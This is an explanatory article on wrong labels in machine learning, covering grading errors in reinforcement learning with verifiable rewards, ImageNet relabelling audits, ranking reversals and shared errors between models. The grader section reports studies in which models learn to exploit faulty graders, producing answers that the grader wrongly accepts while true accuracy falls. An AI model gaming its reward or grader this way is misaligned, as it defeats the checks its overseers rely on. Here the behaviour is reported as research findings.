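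The same language model labelled both the training and the test data. If it consistently mislabelled some kind of message, Laya would learn the mistake and the test would count it as correct. The second labeller gives a rough idea of what such mistakes look like. On questions with a choice of options, it disagreed with the first 33 times, and between 11 and 18 of its answers were the confusable partner, depending on how the partners were worked out. Random choice among the wrong options would have given about 9. Disagreements between language models therefore seem to lean towards confusable options, although 33 cases are too few to say how strongly.

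### Learning from an automatic grader

Many language models now learn from grades as well as labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program grades each one, usually with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For mathematics, the grader compares the final answer to an answer key. For code, it runs tests. A common training method then compares each grade to the others in its group:

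advantage = (grade − group average) / standard deviation of the group's grades

If one answer in four passes, its advantage is about +1.7 and the other three each get about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all four answers get the same grade, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Graders sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a grader that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A set of tests may pass a program with a bug that none of the tests covers. The survey finds that graders that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language models used as graders tend to err by accepting wrong ones.

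### Random grading errors

Suppose a grader accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, purely by chance. A right answer passes with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

When the two error rates are equal, J is the same 1 − 2δ that appeared in Angluin and Laird's model of random flips. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, it changes over time according to

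dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the grades. Only J can change the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, however noisy the grader is. If it is zero the model learns nothing, and if it is negative wrong answers take over. When the researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights to write Python programs, its accuracy rose or fell on either side of J = 0 as predicted. The theory also requires the model to give a right answer occasionally from the start, since training can only strengthen answers that it already produces.

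Grading errors can slow training considerably. With a perfect grader, the error rate p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², so cutting it to a tenth takes about three times as long. If the grader rejects some right answers at random, p falls only as 1/t, and the same improvement takes ten times as long. Real training runs end before that much time has passed. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 with correct grades, but 16.0 or 14.6 at J = 0.3, depending on which kind of error was more common.

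In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured a smaller loss. They trained Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed all the grades in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 point of the score with correct grades. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped sharply. The test had only 90 problems, and the uncertainty at 20% allows for a loss of nearly 3 points.

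Reversing a whole group does less harm than drawing errors separately for each answer. A reversal turns every advantage A in the group into −A, so if it happens with probability δ, the average advantage is (1 − 2δ)A, which keeps the answers in the same order. Separate errors can change the order within a group. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it only to 0.891. Most of these comparisons rest on a few runs.

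Random errors have done serious damage in some studies that Gupta and Joshi review. In one, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of problems had reversed grades, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only a delay. Qwen2.5-7B, in the same study, still reached 72% on a mathematics test with 40% of grades reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Another study found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Training in that study ran for a fixed length without a common safeguard against large updates, and restoring the safeguard recovered about 6 points.

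Much of the evidence for tolerance also comes from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a version of Qwen. Completely random grades, with J = 0, improved one Qwen model's score on a popular mathematics test by 21 points, which they could not have done by teaching it mathematics. The same model could complete more than half of that test's problems word for word from their opening part, so it had probably seen them before. (Researchers still disagree about how the random grades brought out the improvement.)

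### Grading errors tied to a property of the answer

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic grading errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They used sums of long decimal numbers, because a program can check the answers perfectly, and built known faults into the grader. Some faults were random. Others were systematic, so the grader always accepted wrong answers, or always rejected right ones, that had a certain property. The table shows how many new sums each model got right after training.

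| Grading during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| half of wrong answers accepted at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| half of right answers rejected at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| right answers rejected if they use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| wrong answers accepted if within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| all answers accepted if they have a feature compatible with sound work | 64.3% | 54.3% |
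| all answers accepted if they have a feature that goes with failed work | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When graders wrongly rejected correct answers in a consistent pattern, they did little lasting harm, because the models learned to write answers in a form the grader accepted. Random rejections hurt OLMo more, since it could not avoid them. Systematic rejections can still block learning if they cover a whole subject, because every answer in that subject gets the same grade.

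Wrong acceptances were much worse when they followed a pattern. The share of wrong labels in a dataset stays the same throughout training, but here the model writes the answers itself, so it can produce more and more of the kind that the grader wrongly accepts. A grader that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. Nearly all answers then passed, so the rewards provided little signal for improvement. In the last row of the table, the rewarded habit also replaced sound working, and the model lost the ability it had started with.

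Egashira and colleagues tested which properties are dangerous by training OLMo 51 times, each time with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing a different short phrase. They calculated each phrase's conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing it would have had under correct grading. When a phrase was common, a negative value led to collapse and a positive value made the model plateau below its potential. Rare phrases with a negative value usually disappeared from the model's answers before they did any harm.

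A grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to the outcome of training. When the researchers had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, it made fewer errors at first but the results were worse. The consistency of the errors also mattered. When the grader passed answers with the most harmful feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to produce that feature, and training went almost as well as with correct grades. The main patterns held for a model with 32 billion weights, but all the experiments used a single arithmetic task and faults that the researchers had designed.

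Graders with natural faults have had more mixed effects. Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with the judgements of a language model. Training with a judge of 30 billion weights gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with correct grades. A judge of 4 billion weights gave a best score of only 0.704, and its grades kept rising while the true score fell. The model seems to have learned its grader's mistakes, although the researchers note that their measurements don't prove this. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which incomplete tests accepted some faulty programs, which raised grades during training by 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. Those errors also followed a pattern, but the model apparently had no way to cause more of them.

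### Wrong answer keys

A perfect grader still gives wrong grades if the answer key is wrong. Earlier studies reported that models could learn almost as well from a key full of errors as from a correct one. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a dataset behind that claim and found that 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right or couldn't be confirmed as wrong. They removed these answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again.

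The wrong answers in this key were the model's own typical mistakes. Replacing 10% of the key with them lowered the model's scores across several mathematics tests by 1.5 points, and the drop grew steadily to 9.8 points when the whole key was wrong. With the key entirely wrong, the model did no better than one graded only on whether it put an answer in the required format.

Using random numbers as the key did more damage, leaving the model 7% to 28% below its accuracy before training. This is consistent with the results for random grading errors, because if every entry in the key is wrong, the grader rejects every right answer, so *b* is 1 and J can't be positive. Zhu and Kang didn't compare the two kinds of key at lower error rates, where random entries might have been less harmful than the other kind.

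They also tested mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with the database queries that answer them. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. They didn't test the same number of random errors, so the study doesn't show how much of that loss came from mistakes that followed a pattern.

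## The wrong labels found in ImageNet and other datasets

In most of the experiments so far, researchers introduced the wrong labels themselves, so they knew how many there were and what pattern they followed. In an ordinary dataset, somebody has to find the errors first. Auditors have estimated that roughly one in ten ImageNet labels is wrong, and many of these errors result from how the dataset's builders collected the photographs. On the mislabelled images in one audit, the models that best matched the original labels were among the worst at matching the corrected ones. That result may partly reflect how the auditors found the errors.

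### Ten test sets checked by crowdworkers

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten popular datasets, concentrating on the test sets, which researchers hold back from training to measure a model's accuracy. An algorithm flagged examples where a trained model confidently disagreed with the recorded label. Five paid workers on Mechanical Turk then judged whether each example showed the recorded label, the model's preferred label, both or neither. The researchers counted an example as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the recorded label alone. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors.

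The workers checked every candidate in eight of the datasets. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many, so the workers checked samples of 2,500 and 1,000, and the researchers scaled up the results. The last column of the table counts only labels that a majority of workers rejected, choosing either the model's label or "neither".

| Dataset | Contents | All errors | Plainly wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
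| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% | 3.6% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 1.54% | 0.8% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% | 3.4% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 10.12% | 7.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | posts to online forums | 1.09% | 0.4% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% | 0.7% |
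| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% | 1.6% |
| AudioSet | short sound clips | 1.35% | no breakdown |

The error rates average 3.3%. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had passed over.

The difference between the last two columns is proportionally largest for the film reviews. For 552 of the 725 errors in these reviews, Northcutt and colleagues found no majority for any answer. A review is labeled negative if its writer gave the film 4 or less out of 10, and positive if the writer gave it 7 or more. Someone can write a lukewarm review and still give the film a 7, and readers will then disagree about whether "positive" is wrong. QuickDraw comes from a game in which players draw a named object, so a wrong label there often means that the player drew the object badly.

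More specialised language datasets can have much higher error rates. In BIRD, for example, Zhu and Kang had to correct more than half of the examples they checked.

### Labels that are wrong and labels that are incomplete

Northcutt and colleagues worked with an experienced labeller to find out what the algorithm had missed in ImageNet. They reviewed 934 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones without knowing which were flagged, and spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with the crowdworkers' 5. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of the dataset was unflagged, the missed errors would amount to about 14% of all images. Adding the 6% already found brings ImageNet's estimated error rate close to 20%.

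That figure includes images with more than one correct label, so fewer than a fifth of the labels are false. In more than half of the unflagged errors, the recorded label and the model's suggestion were both right, as when a photograph labelled "hamster" also shows a cup. Only 6.9% of the unflagged images had a label that didn't fit. Combining this with the experts' results for the flagged images gives about 9% plainly wrong labels in the whole set.

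Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by relabelling all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers use as a test set because the official test labels are secret. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every prominent object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They rejected about 12% of the original labels. Of all the images, 5.5% showed an object from one other class instead, 2.8% showed objects from several other classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class.

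A third of the images showed objects from more than one class or an object with several valid labels. Earlier estimates ranged from 15% to 22%, and much of the difference comes from how thoroughly annotators search the images. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to identify every visible object, which turned up socks and car wheels only a few dozen pixels across. The researchers later limited the task to objects that people notice immediately.

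The earlier relabelling studies used different methods, and each method affects what counts as an error:

- Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked people what they saw in 10,000 images for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). For 150 images, no annotator at all selected the ImageNet label. That is only 1.5%, but a single "yes" was enough to save a label.
- Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, kept the original label wherever six models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 images to five crowdworkers each. A mistake that all six models had learned would therefore have escaped review.
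- Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues had three experts check every distinct prediction that about 70 models made on 20,000 of the images, also in 2020.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, tested how complete Shankar and colleagues' labels were by reviewing all 676 apparent mistakes that a newer, very accurate model made on those images. In 298 cases, or 44%, the model's answer was right or defensible, or the recorded label was faulty. The title refers to a photograph labelled "dough", which the model called a bagel. The reviewers judged the other 378 cases to be real mistakes, about 40% of them obvious to a person. For 221 images, the model gave an answer that none of the earlier models had proposed, and the reviewers accepted 140 of these. So even a careful relabelling can overlook valid answers if no model suggested them.

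Relabelling studies also disagree with each other. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) compared several in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. They found that 57% of the validation set had been covered by more than one study, and that the studies gave identical labels for only a little over half of those images. Any precise error rate for ImageNet therefore depends on which study's corrections one accepts.

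### Which errors the process would repeat

Northcutt and colleagues describe the errors in these datasets as "primarily systematic mislabeling, not just random noise". Their evidence is that people could usually see what was wrong and that similar classes get confused with each other. This rules out unreadable images and uniformly random flips, but it doesn't show that another round of labelling would produce the same errors, because class-conditional noise would also concentrate errors between similar classes.

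Better evidence comes from how ImageNet's builders worked. They searched the web for each class name, then asked crowdworkers whether each picture showed that class, without offering any alternatives. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "passenger car", which a worker might well accept unless "school bus" was also an option. The same search and question would probably have let in more pictures of the same kind.

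The errors are also concentrated in certain classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an audit in which ecologists helped to check 13,450 validation images in 269 classes, mostly wild animals. The auditors found that 12% of the labels were wrong overall, but over 90% were wrong in some classes. Each class has about 50 validation images. If every class had the same 12% error rate, a typical class would have about six wrong labels, and a class with 45 would almost never occur.

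The class "black-footed ferret" is one of the most mislabeled. An expert working with Kisel and colleagues found that only one of its 50 validation images showed that species and that 80% showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. Domestic ferrets also make up 40% of the class "polecat" and 10% of "weasel". About 60% of the domestic ferrets in these classes are labeled "black-footed ferret", so an ideal learner would give any domestic ferret that label. The class name probably caused the confusion, since it lists "ferret" as a synonym.

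"Tiger cat" has a different problem. The name can mean a striped house cat or a small South American wild cat, and the class also contains many tigers. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures, on the training images. It classified 24% of the "tiger cat" images as tigers, along with 99% of the images in the tiger class. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so if OpenCLIP is right, about a fifth of the tigers in these two classes are labelled "tiger cat". A fifth is far too few to put tigers in general in the reversal region. An averaging model would still classify new tigers correctly, unless the mislabelled tigers share some recognisable feature, while a memorising model might classify a fifth of new tigers as tiger cats.

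Other faults in the class list produce errors that are closer to random. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and OpenCLIP assigned 45% of the laptops to "notebook". ImageNet also separates "sunglasses" from "sunglass", which was meant to be a lens for starting fires but contains ordinary sunglasses. In these overlapping classes, the recorded label depends mostly on which search happened to find the picture. The overlap is a permanent fault in the dataset, but a model often can't predict which of the two labels a picture received.

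ImageNet's builders in effect collected and labelled images twice, because they gathered the validation images up to three years after the training images. ImageNet has no kayak class, and both sets include kayaks labelled "canoe". The training images in that class are mostly canoes, with many kayaks, while the validation images are all kayaks.

A cleaner test is to compare the labels a photograph receives when it goes through the process twice. Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation images with an exact copy in the training set, and in every case the two copies had different labels. The builders had probably removed copies within the same class, which would leave only the conflicting pairs and make the labeling look less consistent than it was. Some of the photographs may also show both of the labeled objects.

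The process may lead to the same mistakes in later datasets. Volkov and colleagues examined six test sets that use ImageNet's classes with different pictures, looking at images where two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. On ImageNet, the shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time according to the new labels. On ImageNetV2, a later set whose builders followed the original procedure closely, the shared answer differed from the recorded label 11.2% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the excess to at least 436 wrong labels. This assumes that the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets. The same assumption is doubtful for some of the other test sets, such as ImageNet-A, whose creators chose photographs that classifiers get wrong.

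The flagging algorithm would tend to miss the most systematic errors because it relies on a network's prediction differing from the recorded label. A network trained on hundreds of pictures of domestic ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" would tend to predict that label too. Relabelling can also hide such errors. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a class rather than discard its pictures. For example, the class "ear" officially means a spike of grain, but nearly all its images show corn, so they changed the definition to match. Those labels would count as errors under the original definition. ImageNet contains both scattered and repeatable errors, but none of these audits measures how many there are of each.

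### Evidence that models learned the labelling habits

Beyer and colleagues found signs that networks pick up more than the contents of the photographs. More than three quarters of the photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and each of those is a class of its own. A model that recognised every object but picked one of the valid labels at random would match the recorded label 29.9% of the time. Two of the best networks of 2020 matched it 71.1% of the time, and VGG-16, an older network, 60.0%. They had evidently learned which label ImageNet tends to record for such scenes. (This needn't be a mistake in the labels, since a person might also pick out the computer as the main subject.)

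The networks didn't learn all the errors, though. Beyer and colleagues looked at images where a model disagreed with the original label and the new labels accepted only one of the two answers. Early models were usually wrong on these images, but recent models were right more often than the original labels. A model that had copied every labelling error couldn't have done this. Some of the recent models had also learned from other data, which may have helped.

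### The ranking reversal

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 trained networks on ImageNet. Correcting the labels barely changed the networks' ranking on the whole test set, but changed it greatly on the 1,428 images for which a majority of workers had chosen the model's label over the recorded one. On these images, NASNet had given the recorded wrong label most often, and it fell from 1st to 29th place when scored against the corrected labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to first.

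The networks came from PyTorch and Keras, two software libraries that distribute ready-trained models.

| Network | Library | Gave the recorded wrong label | Gave the corrected label | Rank on recorded labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet (large) | Keras | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | Keras | 17.7% | 68.3% | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
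| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet | PyTorch | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | PyTorch | 9.7% | 63.7% | 32 | 32 |
| ResNet-18 | PyTorch | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

Even NASNet gave the corrected label more than three times as often as the wrong one. Its advantage on the rest of ImageNet also outweighs its losses here, because these images make up only 2.9% of the set the researchers could score. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 in corrected accuracy if such images made up about 9% of the set, which is plausible for a company's own data.

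The researchers saw the same trend among 13 networks on CIFAR-10, but that comparison uses only 18 corrected images. VGG-11 got 12 of them right and the larger VGG-19 got 7, so the result depends on a few images.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest two main explanations. Larger networks may have enough capacity to learn the pattern of errors that the training and validation labels share, while smaller ones learn only the broader rule. Alternatively, designers of newer networks may have kept whatever raised accuracy on the flawed test set, including choices that helped only because they matched its errors. They also mention that networks may react differently to the shift from the original labels to the corrected ones. They leave open which explanation is right.

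Designers' choices could have favoured errors found only in the 50,000 images of the original validation set, or errors that the labelling process repeats. Beyer and colleagues mention an earlier finding that improvements on that set carried over fully to ImageNetV2, whose images were new. This is evidence against much tuning to one-off errors. It doesn't rule out tuning to repeated errors, because those gains would also carry over to new images. Such tuning would be hard to distinguish from models learning the error pattern in training.

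### How the search for errors may have favoured some networks

A simpler explanation is that the way the researchers chose the images favoured networks like the one that flagged them. Suppose two networks, A and B, each predict the correct class for 70 of 100 mislabelled images, independently of each other. If the researchers use A to find the errors, they find the 70 images that A got right. A scores 100% on those images and B only 70%. Using B instead would reverse the scores.

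In ImageNet the flagging network was a ResNet-50, and the workers could confirm only its own best guess as the corrected label. On the 1,428 images, this network would therefore score 100% on the corrected labels and 0% on the recorded ones by construction. A similar network would share some of that advantage. (The PyTorch ResNet-50 in the table falls well short of 100%, presumably because the researchers trained the flagging version further.)

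The full results contain several signs of this effect. ResNet-50 ranks 2nd in its PyTorch version and 28th in its Keras version. The two versions have the same design and size, so capacity can't explain the 7-point gap between them, which is about as large as the gap between the PyTorch version and NASNet. Seven designs appear in both libraries, and the PyTorch version of six of them did better on the corrected labels. PyTorch networks took the first twelve places, while NASNet and Xception came from Keras. The researchers don't say which library supplied the flagging network, but the pattern would make sense if it was PyTorch.

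Small networks in general didn't do well either. AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, a deliberately tiny design, were near the bottom on the recorded labels and took the last three places on the corrected ones. ResNet-18's score is also suspiciously good. On 11% of the images it gave an answer that was neither the recorded nor the corrected label, compared with 14% for NASNet. ResNet-18 is the weaker network, so one would expect it to make more such mistakes, unless the images were easy for networks like it.

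Wrong corrections could add to the effect. In one photograph labelled "tick", the workers accepted the flagging network's answer, "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider. A network that resembled the flagging one could be marked correct for making the same mistake. Of the 934 flagged images that experts reviewed, the experts accepted the network's label for 165 and the crowdworkers for 205. Careless workers can't fully explain the reversal, though, because it remained when the researchers kept only the 468 images on which all five workers agreed.

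NASNet gave the recorded wrong labels three times as often as ResNet-18. It may have learned more of the errors, but the way the images were selected could also produce this difference. The network that flagged the images never gives their recorded labels, so networks that resemble it would rarely give them either. The original comparison can't separate these two explanations.

### What later relabelling adds

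Volkov and colleagues partly checked these corrections by using their own labels to rescore four newer models on 1,398 of the images that Northcutt and colleagues had corrected to a single other label. EVA-02, a large network trained on ImageNet, matched 56.3% of the old corrections, slightly less than GPT-5.4's 57.3%. With the new labels, EVA-02 scored 69.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.5%. At least for these models, the ranking depended on the quality of the corrections. The new labels are more lenient, however, because an image can have several.

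A reversal also appears in images that no ResNet selected. In Volkov and colleagues' relabelling, 2,763 images had exactly one correct label and it differed from the recorded one. EVA-02 ranked first on ImageNet's original labels but last of ten models on these images, with 35.6%. GPT-5.4 rose from eighth to first, with 46.1%. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose language model that also accepts images, so this mainly compares models trained to reproduce ImageNet's labels with models that weren't.

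*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to calculate how often each model repeated the recorded errors. It uses an earlier version of the new labels, covering 31,250 images. EVA-02 matched the original label on 90.1% of these images and was correct under both the original and new labels on 84.4%. On the remaining 5.8%, or 1,800 images, it matched an original label that the annotators had rejected in favour of another. There were 2,972 such labels, so EVA-02 repeated about 61% of them. The same calculation gives these results for other models:

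| Model | How it learned to name classes | Match with original labels | Rejected labels it repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels | 90.1% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet labels | 88.2% | 58% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | ImageNet labels | 85.3% | 55% |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbours | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 54% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | text paired with pictures | 84.1% | 48% |
| DINOv3, text version | text paired with pictures | 81.0% | 44% |
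| GPT-4o | general training on text and images | 76.4% | 38% |

SigLIP 2 serves as a rough control for the networks trained on ImageNet labels. It matches the original labels about as often as EfficientNetV2-XL does, but repeats 48% of the rejected ones, compared with 55% for EfficientNetV2-XL. The two versions of DINOv3 differ in the same direction, though they also differ in size. Training on ImageNet's labels therefore seems to add some copied errors. But most of the repeated errors also occur in SigLIP 2, which didn't learn its class names from those labels. Many of the photographs may look like the wrong class. SigLIP 2 may also have learned the same errors from the web text it was trained on, since ImageNet's builders found their pictures through web searches. In some cases, the original label may be right and the new one wrong.

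These relabelling studies also have a selection problem, because annotators saw suggestions from models. In a second check of the disputed images, Kisel and colleagues showed annotators GPT-4o's answer among several anonymous options. The annotators adopted it or added it to their own in about half of the cases examined, and GPT-4o's measured accuracy on the disputed images rose from 34% to 55%. Much of that increase may reflect real corrections, but labels made with a model's help can also inflate the measured accuracy of that model and similar ones.

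The 2026 studies provide less evidence about the effect of model size. Both tested the same two sizes of SigLIP 2, and the larger model matched more of ImageNet's original labels but slightly fewer of the corrections. In Kisel and colleagues' data, the larger model scored 33.9% on mislabelled images with a single correct label, and the smaller one scored 35.3%. In the full relabelling, the scores were closer, at 42.6% and 43.0%. These differences are small and come from a single pair of models, neither of which learned its class names from ImageNet's labels. To find out whether larger networks copy more labelling errors, researchers would need to train one design at several sizes on the same labels and test it on images that people had relabelled without seeing any model's answers.

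## Why two models share the errors of their labels

Engineers add a second classifier hoping it will be right where the first is wrong. If both models learned from wrong labels, the second may fail on the same inputs. Nearly every model that can recognise the inputs affected by a systematic labelling error will learn that error, even if it is trained later on freshly labelled data. Random flips cause many shared failures only if both models memorise the same flipped labels. Class-conditional errors fall between these two cases.

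### The joint failure rate

Suppose two models have error rates p₁ and p₂. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the inputs. In general,

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the error correlation, and each square root is the standard deviation of one model's error indicator. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation.

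*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measures the correlation between the errors of pairs of language models that judge whether statements are true. It also gives the limits that the two error rates place on how often both models fail together. This joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller error rate, and it can't fall below zero or the sum of the two error rates minus 1, whichever is larger. Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% would fail together on 0.5% of inputs if their errors were independent. If the worse model also made every mistake the better one makes, they would fail together on 5%. The correlation would then be 0.69, the highest value these error rates allow. It can reach 1 only when both models have the same error rate.

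A lower correlation between two models' errors doesn't always mean fewer joint failures, because joint failures also depend on how often each model errs. Suppose an engineer wants to back up a model that errs on 5% of inputs. One candidate also errs on 5%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first model's, so the two would fail together on 1.7% of inputs. Another candidate has a correlation of 0.2 but errs on 10%, so that pair would fail together on 1.8%.

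### Why separately trained models fail together

Now suppose that each model has its own training data, that the same labelling process produced both datasets, and that the engineers train both models in the same way. The models' errors are usually not independent, even though nothing passes from one model to the other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* for programs that different people write independently to the same specification, and their argument carries over to trained models.

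Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly trained model is wrong on input x. For any one input the two models' errors are independent, so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both wrong) = average of θ(x)² = p² + variance of θ(x)

where p, the average of θ(x), is the error rate of either model. The covariance of the two error indicators is therefore the variance of θ(x) across inputs, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives ρ. The correlation is 0 only if every input is equally likely to cause an error. It is 1 if some inputs always cause an error and the rest never do.

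Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely and both coins are tossed under the same one, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

The effect can be much larger when errors are rare. In one invented example, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the worst input causes only one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Based on these figures, two programs would fail together on about 6 inputs in a million, which is 145 times as often as independence predicts, although the correlation is only 0.03. An engineer would need 17 such programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, while a calculation that assumed independence would give 5.

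These results are averages over all the pairs that the same process could produce, and a particular pair may do better or worse. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On average, groups of three that took a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

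Two models trained in different ways have their own error probabilities, θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), and the covariance of these two functions replaces the variance. The covariance can be zero or negative when the models tend to err on different inputs. A systematic label error tends to increase it by raising both probabilities on the same inputs.

### The same 3% of wrong labels in three patterns

The formula for θ(x) makes it possible to compare kinds of label error at the same error rate. Suppose a task has ten equally common classes, including cats and dogs, and 3% of the labels are wrong. There are three versions:

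- Every label has a 3% chance of flipping to one of the other nine classes at random.
- Annotators call 30% of cats dogs, and chance decides which cats.
- One recognisable kind of cat makes up 30% of all cats, and annotators always call it a dog.

We assume that wrong labels cause all of the models' mistakes. An averaging model gives the most frequent label for inputs of the same kind. A memorising model's answer is like a fresh draw from the labels annotators record for such inputs. The table shows how often two models are both wrong.

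| Pair of models | Random flips | 30% of cats, by chance | One kind of cat, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| averaging | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| memorising, separate data | 0.09% | 0.9% | 3% |
| nearest-neighbour, same data and same distance measure | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Averaging models fail only in the last column, where the mislabelled cats form a reversal region. In the other two columns, the right label is always the most frequent.

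For memorising models with separate data, θ(x) is the share of wrong labels at each input. With random flips, θ(x) is 3% everywhere, so its variance is zero and both models are wrong on 0.03² = 0.09% of inputs. In the second version, θ(x) is 30% for cats and zero for everything else. Both models are wrong on 9% of cats, or 0.9% of all inputs, so the correlation between their errors is about 0.28. In the third version, both models are wrong on every cat of the affected kind, or 3% of all inputs, and the correlation is 1. Each model has a 3% error rate in all three versions, but joint errors are 33 times as common in the third as in the first.

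The nearest-neighbour models in the bottom row copy the label of the same training example. If that label is wrong by chance, both models repeat the error.

The middle figure of 0.9% is a minimum. Nakkiran and Bansal found that a memorising network repeats such errors on new cats at about the rate found in the training labels, but it may do so more often on some cats than on others. That would add variance to θ(x) and so increase joint failures. They tested how closely errors follow the label probabilities on individual images by training 100 kernel classifiers on different samples of handwritten digits, with 40% of the zeros labelled as ones. For each test digit, they compared the classifiers' mix of answers with the probabilities of the recorded labels. The difference averaged 0.036, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This average is weak evidence because only about a tenth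 of the digits are zeros, so classifiers that never repeated the error would have scored about 0.04.

### Joint failures that a comparison would reveal

If both models are wrong but give different answers, an engineer who compares their outputs will notice the failure. The next table breaks down the results for memorising models trained on separate data.

| Outcome | Random flips | 30% of cats, by chance | One kind of cat, always |
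|---|---|---|---|
| one model wrong | 5.82% | 4.2% | 0 |
| both wrong, different answers | 0.08% | 0 | 0 |
| both wrong, same answer | 0.01% | 0.9% | 3% |

With random flips, when both models fail, they pick the same wrong class only one time in nine. In the other two versions, every wrong answer is "dog", so every joint failure is a matching failure. Joint failures are therefore ten times as common with chance errors among cats as with random flips, and matching failures are ninety times as common.

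Only systematic errors therefore produce matching failures in averaging models with plenty of data. The same is nearly true of memorising models if the errors are random flips over many classes and the models have separate data. But random errors also produce matching failures in memorising models when the errors favour one wrong class or when two models copy the same flipped labels.

Systematic errors are harder to avoid because the labelling process itself produces them. A new dataset from the same process will contain more cats of the same kind labelled "dog". Changing the starting weights or the network's design doesn't change those labels. A different design can still help if the model averages over the labels and is too crude to tell the affected cats from the others.

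### Shared flips as an exception

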